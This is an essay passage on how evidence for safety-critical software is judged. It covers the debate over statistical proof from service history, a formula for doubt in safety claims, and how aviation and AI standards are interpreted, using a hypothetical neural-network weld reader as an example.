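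Engineers disagree about whether past service is good evidence even for the same software. A guidance-only annex to IEC 61508 links each SIL to a number of demands handled without a failure. For 95 per cent confidence, it gives 3,000 demands at SIL 2 and 300,000 at SIL 4, enough to show the strictest failure rate in each level's range. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, found the annex sparse and sometimes misleading, and set out to replace it.

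DO-178C accepts service history as an alternative way to meet some objectives, but aviation has made little use of it. Its predecessor, DO-178B, stated that the available methods for estimating software error rates were not trustworthy enough. Ferrell and Ferrell describe the effect as "a virtual moratorium" on such methods. A committee later tried to set minimum service periods for ground-based air traffic systems but could not agree on any. *Final Report for Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience* (Mutuel, Bayle and Aime, 2016) turned the existing guidance into a series of questions for applicants. Most routes through the questions led applicants to discard the service history, with a limited exception at Level D.

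Companies would like more credit for service history because it would let them use commercial and open-source software that wasn't developed to an aviation standard. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, published by Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club, oppose this. The usual calculation treats each use of the software like a coin toss, with the same chance of success every time. They argue that this assumption seldom holds. A program with a 16-bit counter could work 65,535 times and fail on the next. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without a fault, and fail on 29 February 2020. Running a million copies for an hour each also doesn't show that one copy will run for two hours.

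Daniels and Tudor prefer to rely on careful development and mathematical proof. They say that in nearly 30 years, no airliner has been lost because software developed to DO-178B or DO-178C failed to implement its requirements. They also cite a trial on car software containing 48 deliberate errors. People using ordinary review, a commercial tool or a formal tool all found the 48, but those using the formal tool were 60 to 80 per cent faster and found a 49th that nobody had planted. Tudor's company makes the formal tool, and the trial measured how quickly people found errors, not how safe the software was in use.

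The statisticians' reply in the same journal, *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (Ladkin, 2022), argues that these examples break the method's own rules. An engineer has to define a trial with a known starting state, and the result of one trial must not affect the next. If the software restarts before each trial, the counter never fills up. If the date affects the result, it is one of the inputs, and four years without a leap day are not a fair sample of dates. The conclusion also holds only for the same operating environment.

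Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, cite the main software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, as a case where statistical testing worked. The system had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, and testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence. Littlewood and Strigini agree that no test before service can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion hours. But they point out that "30 years of experience" is itself an incomplete statistical argument. To complete it, Daniels and Tudor would have to show that most aircraft systems achieved the target, that they did so because of DO-178B or DO-178C, and how likely the next aircraft type is to achieve it.

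The replies are convincing on the theory, but the rules are easy to break in practice. *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* (Ladkin, 2013) describes a fictional temperature sensor with half a million hours of faultless service. Its maker sells it, with new supporting chips that raise more error signals, to a plant where extreme heat is routine. At earlier plants, operators shut everything down after an extreme event, which reset the sensor. At the new plant it keeps running, so its error log overflows and it fails about every two weeks. The assessor had accepted the sensor's service history because IEC 61508 required only "sufficiently similar" use.

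The weld reader meets some of the conditions better than most software. If the developer freezes the network and it reads each image separately, it has no memory of earlier images, so the counter problem does not arise. Daniels and Tudor accept that the calculation may be valid for simple software of this kind. The environment is the obstacle, because a million hospital scans are not a sample of welds. A record of a few hundred welds from similar plants, with the true condition of each weld established, would be much stronger evidence.

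### Allowing for doubt

Regulators sometimes approve a system on the basis of a claim that later proves wrong, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025), in *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, argue that a risk assessment should include the chance of this. The same authors give a simple formula in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024). Let q be the claimed probability of an accident per flight, p the confidence that the claim is right, and Q the highest probability that is credible if it is wrong. The risk on the next flight is then at most

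pq + (1 − p)Q.

With q at one in a billion, p at 99 per cent and Q at one in 1,000, the result is about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the claimed risk. Almost all of this risk comes from the possibility that the claim is wrong, so claiming a smaller q would not help. Safe operation gradually lowers the estimate. For example, an assessor who is 80 per cent confident in a claim of one in 100,000 needs 1,000 flights without an accident to justify a bound of one in 10,000.

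A backup argument can help sooner, because it limits how bad things can be if the main claim fails. Strigini (2025) notes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that regulators like to see such arguments, and thinks they are right, even though the arguments would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain.

The same reasoning applies to the weld reader, with missed defects in place of accidents. Suppose the operator claims, from medical experience, that the network misses one defect in 1,000. ONR is 80 per cent confident in this claim but thinks the network might miss half of all defects if it is wrong. The bound on the probability of missing a defect is then about 10 per cent, and it would hardly change if the operator claimed one in 10,000. If the network then finds the defects in 29 independent welds, ONR has reasonable evidence that it misses no more than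 one in ten. Using that rate as the worst case lowers the bound to about 2 per cent. A small test on real welds would therefore strengthen the safety case more than a much stronger claim based on medical experience.

Another industry's history could help estimate p. Strigini (2023) suggested studying how often past safety claims were wrong, to learn how much to doubt new claims about each kind of system. But an error rate from claims about conventional aircraft systems would probably be too optimistic for a neural network.

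### Who decides what a standard means?

Engineers in a new industry also have to understand a standard as its writers intended. Inge (2023), in *Can software engineering methods give us better software safety standards?*, describes such standards as often long, hard to digest and awkward to implement as written. This implies that reviewers of the drafts miss problems, and users have to settle the meaning after publication.

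Aviation has several ways to clarify its software standards. DO-248C, a companion to DO-178C, contains answers to common questions, discussion papers and the reasons behind the objectives, but adds no objectives. The Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST), a group of American, Canadian and European regulators, wrote position papers to make interpretation more uniform. The FAA notice *Guidelines for the Approval of Software Changes in Legacy Systems* (2001) addressed frequent misinterpretation of DO-178B for older systems, which an earlier notice had not resolved. The FAA later made another notice on DO-178B permanent by adding it to its standing order, *Software Approval Guidelines*.

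A recent example concerns ARP4754B, SAE International's guidelines for developing aircraft and their systems. In June 2026, SAE issued the *ARP4754B Clarification Notice*, which gives more information on parts of the guidelines that engineers may need clarified before applying them. The notice contains recommendations, not regulatory requirements, and SAE may revise it as engineers gain experience with the guidelines.

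Such documents repair a standard when they settle a real ambiguity in the same way for everyone, but they change it when a company could comply with the original text and still fall short of the interpretation. Daniels and Tudor describe an apparent change of this kind. At a meeting that one of them attended, EASA said that for flight controls it would not rely entirely on development assurance, the approach of DO-178C, to prevent one error from disabling everything. EASA based this position on a 2014 draft it never formally issued. The draft relied on CAST-24, a paper that has since been withdrawn, and in Daniels and Tudor's reading the three research papers behind CAST-24 do not support the position.

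EASA may still be right about the engineering, since a single error that disables the flight controls would be catastrophic. EASA also says it requires independence, not separately written versions of the software. But a supplier could not have learned of the extra requirement from DO-178C, and the FAA interpreted the same text differently.

An interpretation can also weaken a standard. If a committee required "representative" test data and a later note allowed medical scans to count as representative of welds, the clause would no longer protect anyone, even though its wording hadn't changed.

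### Interpreting AI standards

An equivalent of DO-248C for AI standards would need to record the reason for each clause. For example, a clause might require representative data so that test errors predict errors in service. An assessor who knows that reason can see why medical scans are unsuitable for testing a weld reader, and why the clause need not prevent a developer from using them in early training.

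It would also need shared cases, which regulators could provide by publishing short accounts of what a company proposed, which evidence they accepted or rejected, and why, leaving out trade secrets. A case about a weld reader could help an assessor of pipelines or railway track if it described the images, the defect rate and what happened after a miss. Rejected cases would be particularly useful, because companies seldom publicise them.

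Each answer should have a revision date, when the committee moves it into the standard through the normal vote, renews it or withdraws it. That would give everyone a chance to object before an interpretation became a requirement. The committee should also keep a list of the documents that rely on each answer, so that regulators know which of their positions to review if an answer is withdrawn.
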